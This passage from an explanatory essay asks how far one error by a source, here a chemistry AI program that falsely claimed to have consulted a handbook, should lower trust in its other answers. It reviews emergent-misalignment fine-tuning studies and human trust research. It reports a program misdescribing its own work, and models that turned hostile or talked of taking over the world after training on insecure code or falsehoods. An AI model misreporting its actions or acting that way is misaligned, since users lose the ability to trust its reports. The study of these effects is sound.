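She could also run the questions again and tell the program that it may say "I don't know". If it then declines to answer most of the questions it got wrong, many of its errors came from willingness to guess, as Ben's did. She should then check whether it still says "yes" to the new compound. Asking the same question several times is less informative. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong, but a program that repeats a stock phrase will be consistent whether or not it is right. Fisher and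 colleagues mention a similar problem with good liars, who often repeat what they said before.

If the group has only a few old results, she can choose the compounds most similar to the new one, as Tsao and Tseng would choose a similar burglary. Correct answers about all of them would be encouraging, but even 20 out of 20 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14 per cent.

None of this tests whether the false note about the handbook had anything to do with the program's chemistry. The company that made the program could test that with its logs, if its customers allow it. It would draw a random sample of exchanges in which the program gave a checkable answer and a note saying where the answer came from. One person would compare the notes with the logs, and another would check the answers without seeing the notes. The company would then compare how often the answers were wrong when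 the notes were false and when they were true, separately for easy and hard questions.

Suppose a fifth of the notes are false, and answers are wrong 15 per cent of the time when the note is false and 5 per cent of the time when it is true. The company would need about 380 exchanges for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it has to split the exchanges by difficulty. That is a small number for a company to check but a lot for one chemist.

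Her "yes" came without a note, so the company should also sort the answers by whether the log contains any calculation or lookup. If answers with no logged work are wrong much more often than other answers to equally hard questions, that would be a reason to doubt the "yes", even if false notes turned out to be harmless.

Comparing exchanges from one program can show whether its answers are more likely to be wrong when the notes beside them are false. Finding out whether programs that often misdescribe their work are also worse at chemistry requires comparing many programs. A comparison of twelve language models, the number Smyth and colleagues used in their study of file reviews, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.73 or higher. Running each model a thousand times would measure its error rates more precisely, but there would still be only twelve models.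 Several versions from one company would add less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

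## Causing errors in one domain and looking for them in others

Even if a company sorts its program's records by difficulty, a cause it has overlooked, such as long conversations, could explain why false notes and wrong answers occur together. An experiment avoids this problem by producing the error on purpose. Suppose a laboratory damages the battery sensors of 100 weather stations chosen at random from 200 identical ones. If those 100 then misread the temperature more often than the others, the damage is almost certainly the cause.

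Researchers can give a language model a lasting habit of error and compare it with almost the same model without that habit. Psychologists can't do this with a witness, though they can mislead her about one detail of a robbery. A model is a set of stored numbers, called parameters, so anyone who has the file can copy it. Researchers train one copy further, or fine-tune it, on a chosen set of questions with false answers. They fine-tune another copy on true answers to the same questions, then test both on other subjects.

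### Why the other copy needs training too

Comparing the falsely trained copy with the original model is not enough, because any training can damage a model, even training on the truth. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, all from Wikipedia. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before the training fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent. When they left out the unfamiliar facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

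The new facts mostly damaged the model's knowledge of similar things. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes instead of city-like names, the model could learn a million new facts and forget almost nothing.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that comparing a falsely trained model with the original can mislead. They trained one copy of a model on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and another on the same statements with the correct capitals. On a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, the falsely trained copy scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original model but only 0.31 points lower than the truthfully trained copy, a difference small enough to be chance. In a similar pair of copies trained on statements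 about the spleen, the falsely trained one lost 8 points, of which only 0.2 were due to the falsehood.

A lower test score doesn't always mean that a model knows less. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that models trained on short factual answers became terse in everything they wrote. On one reasoning test, the marking program could not extract an answer from 45 per cent of their replies, up from 6 per cent before the training.

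Researchers therefore try to measure a model's knowledge, its stated answers and its conduct separately. Tian and Rizoiu did this with a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Eight models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital to the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. In the game, however, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true capitals.

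The game allows one wrong answer in seven, which hides some of the effect. But even on single questions whose answers differ between the two cities, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital only 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for truthfully trained copies. So a model can always choose Berlin when asked to pick between Berlin and Paris, and still answer most other questions as if the capital were Paris.

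The smallest model's new errors were also mostly on questions that depended on the false fact. Its accuracy fell from 69 to 55 per cent on questions where the true and false capitals required different answers, and rose slightly, from 73 to 76 per cent, where they required the same answer.

### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Many experiments of this kind have looked for bad conduct rather than factual mistakes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. In this research, a misaligned reply is roughly one that is hostile, deceptive or harmful, whether or not it contains a factual error.

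In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless falsehoods could have the same effect. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the most extreme.

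The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B on answers at each level of wrongness and on correct answers. They then asked the copies open-ended questions unrelated to the training. In mathematics, 4 per cent of replies were misaligned after training on the mildest wrong answers, compared with more than 60 per cent after training on the most extreme. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three domains. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, apart from modest losses after some of the trivia training.

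When the copies answered new questions from the training domain in their own words, their answers were about as wrong as the training examples. But when they had to choose from a list, they still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment, because the model is producing statements that it still represents as false.

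Comparing the five levels can't answer the question, because the answers become more absurd as they become more false. A model that has learned to talk nonsense about the Eiffel Tower may simply talk nonsense about other things too.

In their next experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model had already learned, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they collected two sets of answers to 120 everyday questions, one based on the true fact and the other on a false one, such as a victory for Remain. Every copy of the model trained on a false set asserted the false fact. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how far each copy still represented the original fact as true.

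The more the true fact survived inside a copy, the more misaligned its replies were. The correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on a set from Britain's AI Security Institute. The 0.96 seems to exclude a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the pattern predicts. With only a dozen facts, the true value of the 0.77 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

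These are still correlations. The researchers chose which facts to falsify, but they didn't control how much belief in the true fact survived, and that may depend on other differences between the facts.

Another comparison handles this better because it keeps the fact the same. The researchers had got the false answers by telling a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. They got a second set by describing a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and telling the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the copies saw only the questions and answers.

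Presenting the falsehood as part of a coherent world reduced misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, it helped on one set of questions and made no difference on the other. For a few facts, the reduction was tiny.

Most copies trained on the coherent version came to represent the false fact as true, as expected if the researchers' explanation is right. But these copies were less misaligned than the others even when the same amount of true belief survived, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation. The two sets of answers also differed in wording. If belief does matter, the courts had some reason to treat lies as worse than mistakes, since training a model to say what it disbelieved made it behave worse than training it to be mistaken did.

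All of this comes from one method of fine-tuning, applied to models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

### Bad conduct and wrong answers

The chemist wants to know about factual errors, not misaligned replies. *Knowingly Wrong* looks reassuring about factual errors at first, because copies that had learned false arithmetic kept their general knowledge.

However, the general-knowledge test may have missed the kind of error that matters to her. At least in the single-fact experiments, it measured the probability a model assigned to each answer's letter. By a similar measure, the copies still got the answers right in their training domain, even while they stated wrong ones in conversation. So a good score doesn't show that a copy would have given true answers about other subjects in its own words.

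In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. The models scored lower on general knowledge across subjects but gave almost no misaligned replies. When the researchers instead used advice in the voice of an evil character, the models became misaligned but kept their general knowledge.

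Su and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. That may partly explain why incorrect advice looked harmless in their study.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested conduct and truthfulness in the same models. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code, and ran the training twice for each model. To measure conduct, they had the models complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model completed that sentence with "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code. To measure truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

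Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 24 runs, truthfulness fell significantly in 13 and conduct worsened in seven. Only five runs showed both, and chance would produce about four if the two problems were unrelated. A model's misconduct therefore did little to predict whether it had also become less truthful, though a modest link could easily go undetected in so few runs.

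In a second experiment, the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, but only seven became less truthful on TruthfulQA, and larger models tended to lose more truthfulness. Size can't be the only factor, because the model in *Knowingly Wrong* had 27 billion parameters and became severely misaligned.

The amount of training mattered too. In 11 of the 13 code runs that damaged truthfulness, the researchers could have avoided the damage by stopping training earlier, when the model had learned, on average, 99 per cent of the intended skill. A model can therefore be thoroughly bad at one thing before the fault affects anything else the researchers measured.

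How far misalignment spreads also depends on how similar the other questions are to the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this similarity from the model's internal activity before any harmful training. They then trained models on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 questions from real users. The further a question was from the training examples, the less evil the reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it would be weaker for single questions.

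Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing what either recommended. Changes of format like these roughly halved the misalignment on average. If we divide a source's statements into domains by subject alone, such as "medicine", we therefore miss a difference in format that strongly affected how far the fault spread.

### Accuracy can spread too

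If a model's statements in different domains share a cause, then improving its statements in one domain should sometimes improve those in others. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with biographies, summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The researchers had a model write texts in one domain and split them into single claims. They used a probe to remove the claims the model seemed to represent as false, trained the model on what remained, and tested it in the other domains.

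The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Biographies | 29.6 → 68.6 | 31.6 → 55.2 |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 29.6 → 56.8 | 31.6 → 49.2 |
| Biographies | Plots | 13.6 → 59.7 | 47.4 → 53.2 |
| Medical terms | Plots | 13.6 → 54.1 | 47.4 → 46.4 |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 34.6 → 53.6 | 33.2 → 49.2 |
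| Plots | Medical terms | 34.6 → 52.0 | 33.2 → 45.2 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a lot, but the models also made far fewer claims. Before training on biographies, Mistral's explanations of medical terms contained about 66 claims each, roughly 23 true and 43 false. Afterward, they contained about 24, roughly 13 true and 11 false. The model had learned to leave out doubtful claims, but it lost some true ones as well. Before training, it resembled the student in the memory experiments who looked forgetful because he was willing to guess.

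Some of the improvement may have come from writing less. When the researchers trained Mistral on a random selection of claims about people, its accuracy on biographies rose from 29.6 to 53.4 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent when the probe chose the claims. They report no such comparison across domains, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the table came from better judgement.

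Training a model on errors doesn't always make it worse, even on the questions it was trained on. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes models trained on long chains of reasoning. One small model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 13.1 to 36.4 per cent when the chains ended in the right answer, and to 34.6 per cent when they contained errors and ended in wrong answers. The model apparently learned how to work through a problem without memorising the wrong conclusions. A failed attempt at a problem usually contains many sensible steps, unlike an answer that simply gives the wrong location for the Eiffel Tower.

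### From induced errors to natural ones

These experiments show that a fault introduced in one domain can affect others, but not how often the errors people find in ordinary use come from such a fault.

If someone deliberately unplugs a freezer and both the ice cream and the peas spoil, this shows that the two share a cause. But a person who finds spoilt ice cream at home may have bought an old tub, in which case the peas are fine.

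The calculation is similar for the chemist's program. Suppose that one false note in ten comes from a broad fault that raises the rate of wrong chemistry answers from 5 to 30 per cent, and the other nine come from causes that affect nothing else. After seeing one false note, she should expect an error rate of 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5, or 7.5 per cent. She might learn from an experiment that a broad fault raises the rate to 30 per cent, but she needs records of natural errors to learn what share of false notes comes from such a fault.

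The experiments also use far more false statements than a user would see. Tian and Rizoiu used 1,000 false statements about each capital, and each level of wrongness in *Knowingly Wrong* contained 1,672 questions. Those examples changed the models' parameters. Writing the note about the handbook would not normally have changed the parameters of the chemist's program, so the note could be a symptom of an existing fault but could not have caused one.

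None of these studies trained a model to give false accounts of its own work and then tested its knowledge of anything else. The company that made the program could do this. It would train one copy of the model on several thousand correct chemistry answers, with accurate notes about how the program had obtained them. It would train another copy on the same answers with false notes that were just as long and confident. The company would then test both copies on compounds whose stability it knows, asking for ordinary replies as well as choices from a list. It should repeat the training several times, because Schreiber and Goldstein sometimes got different results from the same model and data.

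If the copy with false notes got more compounds wrong, the company would know that a habit of false self-reports can spread to chemistry. If the company found no difference, the chemist would still have to worry that the same fault, such as a reward for pleasing answers, had caused both the note and the "yes" from the beginning.

### Errors left in the conversation

An error can also affect later answers without further training. A language model's input normally contains the earlier conversation, including its own answers. If those answers contain mistakes, the model may make more.

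Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with simple sums in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best model they compared, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

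To find out why, the researchers edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then checked the models' answers at the hundredth turn. To count only new mistakes, they marked an answer correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they planted, the more new mistakes the models made. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate in long conversations when the earlier totals were correct, but they still did worse when errors were planted.

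Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For other models, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

Written reasoning doesn't always protect a model, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, sometimes with a wrong solution in the conversation. They told the models to check that solution before writing a new one. The wrong solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 18 per cent. GPT-5, a stronger model, barely changed on that set, from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent, but lost about 6 percentage points on two others.

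The models in these two studies may have behaved differently because Cheng and colleagues told theirs to read the wrong solution closely, while Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore the old totals and start again from the list of words.

Noticing a mistake is not always enough to protect a model from it. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the solution was wrong, the models' accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. In cases where the model itself had correctly judged the solution to be wrong, some models recovered, and a few did better than they had without the wrong solution. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was still only between 16 and 43 per cent on four sets of competition problems.

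An experiment with a number puzzle suggests that models go wrong because earlier mistakes influence their new attempts. The models had to combine four numbers to make 24. When the conversation already contained a wrong attempt, their new attempts were closer to it in structure than attempts made without it were, even when the model had rejected it.

Repetition makes the problem worse. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's own previous answer to a multiple-choice question. The accuracy of three small models fell by 10 to 42 per cent after one such error, and by 24 to 62 per cent after five repetitions. The researchers also tested seven small models on difficult science questions with four options. After ten repetitions, 75 to 99 per cent of a model's wrong answers were the planted one, compared with the third or so expected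 if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

The models also became more consistent. After ten planted errors, one of them gave the same answer in all 50 attempts at each question. So a user who asks "Are you sure?" several times in one conversation and always gets the same answer learns very little, because the earlier answers may be causing the later ones.

This evidence is closer to ordinary use than the fine-tuning experiments, because Cheng and colleagues used real failed attempts by models. But in all three studies, the planted errors were answers to the same question the model was then asked, or to the same kind of question. None tested whether a false remark about a handbook makes a later answer about a compound less accurate.

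### Asking again in a fresh conversation

The chemist got her "yes" in the morning, before the false note, so the note can't have influenced it. But if she asked about the compound in the middle of a long conversation, earlier mistakes there could have influenced the answer. She can check by asking again in a new conversation.

She should copy the question word for word into a new conversation, add any facts about the compound that she has confirmed herself, and leave out everything the program said earlier. Pointing out the mistakes in the old conversation is not enough, since the models in *Contextual Drag* often did badly even after a warning. The confirmed facts are worth including because Cheng and colleagues found that correct material in the conversation generally helped.

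One fresh answer isn't much evidence, because a model's replies vary by chance. She could ask the question in ten new conversations and compare the answers with ten replies from the point where she asked it in the morning's conversation. She would have to return to that point each time, so that earlier replies couldn't affect later ones.

Suppose the program says "yes" ten times out of ten after the morning's conversation, but only four times out of ten in fresh ones. A difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 90 such tests, so something in the morning's conversation is probably making the program more likely to say "yes". She should then disregard the original answer. She couldn't use the fresh answers to determine whether the compound will keep, since they are split almost evenly.

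If the program answers "yes" in all ten fresh conversations, she can mostly stop worrying about the morning's conversation. But all ten use the same model, so a fault from its training would be present in each. To look for one, she still has to ask the program about compounds her group has already tested.

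## How people carry distrust from one error to other statements

An error can make people doubt statements that it did not affect. After catching the false note about the handbook, the chemist may start checking the program's spelling. Or she may forget the note and believe another like it next week. Psychologists have studied how far distrust spreads after an error, and she can compare her own reaction with their results.

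### Trust in one part or in the whole

Suppose a car's cruise control fails. A driver who stops trusting it but still trusts the parking sensors has *component-specific trust*. If she also starts to doubt the parking sensors, she has *system-wide trust*.

Early experiments found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work from the 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one subsystem sometimes failed, participants' trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

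Experiments with aircraft gauges then found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of faults. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give the aids' reliabilities as 100, 85 or 75 per cent. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

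Someone who averaged the reliability of two aids, one at 100 per cent and the other at 75, would treat both as about 88 per cent reliable. She would trust the good aid too little and the bad one too much, and in a cockpit the second mistake could be worse.

A faulty aid is half of a two-gauge system, so researchers added more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely fitted system-wide trust. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges. One aid was right 70 per cent of the time and the other seven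 were always right, but distrust spread to those seven as well. It spread further when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real failures, both in how people responded to warnings and in how they responded when an aid gave none.

Those eight aids had an average reliability of about 96 per cent, which is little reason to doubt the seven good ones. People also didn't have to rely on the average, because anyone who had watched a perfect aid for long enough had good reason to trust it, whatever the aid beside it did.

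### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and colleagues looked for the same effect in everyday situations. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. Everyone rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen from −3 to +3. Whether the masks had failed accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. Another 120 people imagined a rental car. In one version, the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Whether the light had failed accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in average ratings.

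These are large effects, but each average includes the device that failed, so part of the drop is lost trust in that device rather than in the others. The participants also knew nothing about the other devices except that they belonged to the same aeroplane or car. The same mechanics probably look after the masks and the landing gear, so a passenger who trusts the landing gear slightly less is not obviously making a mistake. The gauge experiments are better evidence of error, because people in them could see that the good aids were working.

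The researchers also tested which personal characteristics predict how far distrust spreads. The only one that did was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21 per cent of the variation in lost trust in the other aeroplane devices and 18 per cent in the car. Age, income, fear of flying and several other characteristics did not predict it. People answered the question about their feelings just after reading about a failure and rating their trust, so both answers may partly reflect the same reaction. Still, the result suggests that annoyance is related to the spread of distrust.

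### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge the parts of a system separately if each part had its own voice. In a simulated phone app, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a house. They could set each light themselves or leave it to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four, one per room, with different names and voices. The automation always worked for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room automation failed 40 per cent of the time while the other rooms' automation kept working perfectly. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

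| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the living room. Among students who heard one voice, trust changed in every room, but it rose in the three working rooms. Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust because students changed their opinion of rooms where nothing had changed. If anything, the kitchen looked better by comparison with the faulty living room, so this is not a case of distrust spreading.

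The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that the students were correcting trust that had been too low. Their trust had averaged below 50 after 12 flawless trials. But the students with four voices saw the rooms for just as long, and their trust in the working rooms did not rise.

It may have mattered that the assistants admitted every failure. Students with a single assistant heard it admit its failures in the living room, which gave them some reason to believe it when it reported success in the kitchen. With four assistants, one assistant's admissions were no evidence about the other three. The experiment did not test this idea. If it is right, a source can gain trust in its other statements by correctly reporting its own errors, but the chemist's program has given her incorrect reports about itself.

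The students' behavior was less affected than what they said. Both groups left the living room to the automation less often after the failures began, and the number of voices did not significantly affect how their use of the rooms changed.

### Where distrust stays put

Distrust of one part of a system can spread to other parts even when they look different. In one experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, four drones differed in colour, wing shape and size, and people still judged them together. The conditions people work under may matter more than how the parts look. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, while the few that ran over several days found component-specific trust.

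How far distrust spreads may also depend on what the parts of a system do. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), people supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different jobs. When the task involving animals became less reliable, people lost trust only in that task. This is weak evidence, because a coding fault in another task compromised the results.

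*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports that among 219 people who judged an expert working with AI support, the expert's failure lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. Distrust may still have spread to the AI or the team, but that effect was much harder to detect than the loss of trust in the expert.

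Robot swarms, on the other hand, seem to elicit system-wide trust. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that the more robots in a swarm had degraded, the less people were willing to rely on it, even after allowing for how well it found its targets. This may be sensible, because robots in a swarm coordinate with their neighbours. A damaged robot can lead others astray, and a swarm with many damaged robots may not keep finding its targets for long.

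### Jurors and inconsistent witnesses

Lawyers deliberately try to spread distrust by pointing out a witness's inconsistencies and inviting jurors to doubt the rest of the testimony. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) tested this with a simulated cross-examination in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*. Inconsistencies about central or peripheral details made the witness seem less credible and the defendant less culpable, but only those about central details led to fewer convictions. This result resembles the old instruction's requirement that a falsehood be material.

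Berman and Cutler (1996), in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making*, showed people one of four versions of a videotaped trial that depended mainly on an eyewitness. In one version the witness was consistent. In the others she added something new in court, contradicted what she had said before the trial, or contradicted herself on the stand. All three kinds of inconsistency made people less likely to convict, and contradictions had a larger effect than new information.

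Judging by the memory experiments, the jurors ranked the inconsistencies correctly. It is less clear whether they reacted too strongly. It is reasonable for jurors to convict less often when the main evidence becomes doubtful, but those experiments give little reason to dismiss the rest of a witness's account.

### From one answer to another

People who use a language model have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 such guesses, using questions from 79 standard tests of models. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

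For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They seem to have had some idea of which subjects are related. A statistical model that the researchers trained on the guesses predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect people's expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not affect those about arithmetic. It also predicted a change in belief more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). This difference is reasonable if people expect the source to be mostly right.

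Some people also made the opposite mistake. After seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it would get a simple sum right, but the model, Llama-2-70B, got it wrong. Vafa and colleagues then compared predictions of people's guesses with the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for someone willing to use a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest match. It matched worst for someone who insisted on 99 per cent confidence, scoring 0.379, because people became too confident in it. But the best score at that level was only 0.392, and 500 pairs of questions may be too few to establish such a small difference.

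Those models are now old, and current ones answer most of the same questions correctly. Later research has focused more on how people reason than on repeating the comparison. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or hard. If it fails a task that humans find easy, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general, and may then avoid using it when it would help them.

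In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to offer less for an AI tool after seeing it fail at easy tasks than at hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, which could be chance, though the experiment can't rule out a difference of two or three cents. A three-box diagram is also not so much easier than a seven-box one that people would be shocked to see the tool fail at it.

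Four extra errors in ten lowered bids much less than they would have if people had expected the success rate they had seen to continue. People who had seen the tool succeed 90 per cent of the time bid 27 cents for a 50-cent prize, which suggests they expected it to succeed about 54 per cent of the time. Those who had seen a 50 per cent success rate bid 21 cents, which suggests they expected 42 per cent. Success on the new tasks also depended on how well people could write instructions for the tool, which may explain some of their caution.

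### When to carry distrust over

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used the same simulated AI for three tasks in random order. It was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. People who estimated the AI's accuracy ten points lower than others did at the end of one task estimated it about three points lower at the start of the next.

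The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. It would be if the participants had known that the researchers set the AI's accuracy on each task separately, but they knew only that they were dealing with one AI. Carrying over three points in ten corresponds to setting *s* at about 0.3 in the earlier calculation. That value seems a sensible guess for a new program doing three different jobs.

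Carrying distrust from one error to other statements stops being sensible when people ignore evidence against doing so. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing that they are not. Biswas and colleagues mention research in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. One algorithm's failure is little reason to distrust another if the two don't share a maker, method or set of data.

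People can also go wrong when they judge programs the way they correctly judge other people. Someone who can define a metaphor can nearly always recognise one, because the same understanding produces both abilities. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research showing that language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. How far we can generalise from one success or failure therefore depends on which abilities go together in that kind of source.

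A common origin is a reason to look for a shared fault, but it does not prove there is one, as was true of Reid's faculties. Names and voices can hide a shared cause as easily as they can suggest one. If Lopez and colleagues had connected all four assistants to a single faulty controller, the students who judged each assistant separately would have been wrong to do so. Customers face the same problem when a company sells one language model as a tutor, a lawyer and a chemist.

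### Forgetting the errors one has noticed

In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject he knows well and sees that the journalist has completely misunderstood it. The reader then turns the page and believes the article on foreign affairs. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it, but he offered no data to show that readers behave this way.

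Biswas and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing it. Only about three-tenths of what people had learned about the AI carried over when the task changed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that, even within a task, 67.3 per cent of reported beliefs did not change at all after people learned whether the AI had been right. Some people may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

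Crichton's reader may have a good reason to trust the foreign news more than the physics coverage, since different journalists write them and physics may be harder to explain. But he may also be miscounting. Suppose an electrician reads 100 newspaper articles, ten of them about electricity. He finds serious errors in four of those ten and notices none in the other 90. He could check only the ten, so the error rate he found is four in ten, not four in 100. The other 90 are not evidence of accuracy, because he would not have noticed any errors in them.

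With only ten articles checked, the paper's true error rate on electricity could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, but even the low end is well above 4 per cent. How far that higher rate applies to its articles on foreign affairs depends on what the two kinds of article share, such as an editor who cuts qualifications from every article.

### Checking one's own reaction

The chemist can start by writing down figures for how reliable she thinks the program is on its own actions, on common solvents and on new compounds, and the figures she would have given the day before. If all three have fallen by the same amount, she is probably reacting to the program as a whole. She should then be able to say what might connect the three, such as training that rewarded pleasing answers. If she can't, she should lower her figures for solvents and new compounds less than her figure for the program's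 own actions.

She can also imagine that the note and the "yes" appeared under different names. If she would then trust the "yes" more, even though she knew the same model had written both, her distrust depends on the label. For the reverse check, she can imagine two unrelated programs sharing one window.

Annoyance is harder for her to notice. She could tell a colleague who was not there only how many statements of each kind she checked and how many were wrong, then ask him to estimate how reliable the source is. If his estimate is much higher than hers, she may still be annoyed about the handbook.

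She should also ask whether the error seems damning only because a person would not have made it. Nobody forgets within seconds whether they opened a book, so a colleague who wrote that note would be lying or unwell, but a language model can write it for much more ordinary reasons.

To avoid forgetting the program's errors, she can list them with the subject of each and look at the list before asking about something she cannot check. The list should also include the statements she checked and found correct, because a list of errors alone can only lower her trust.
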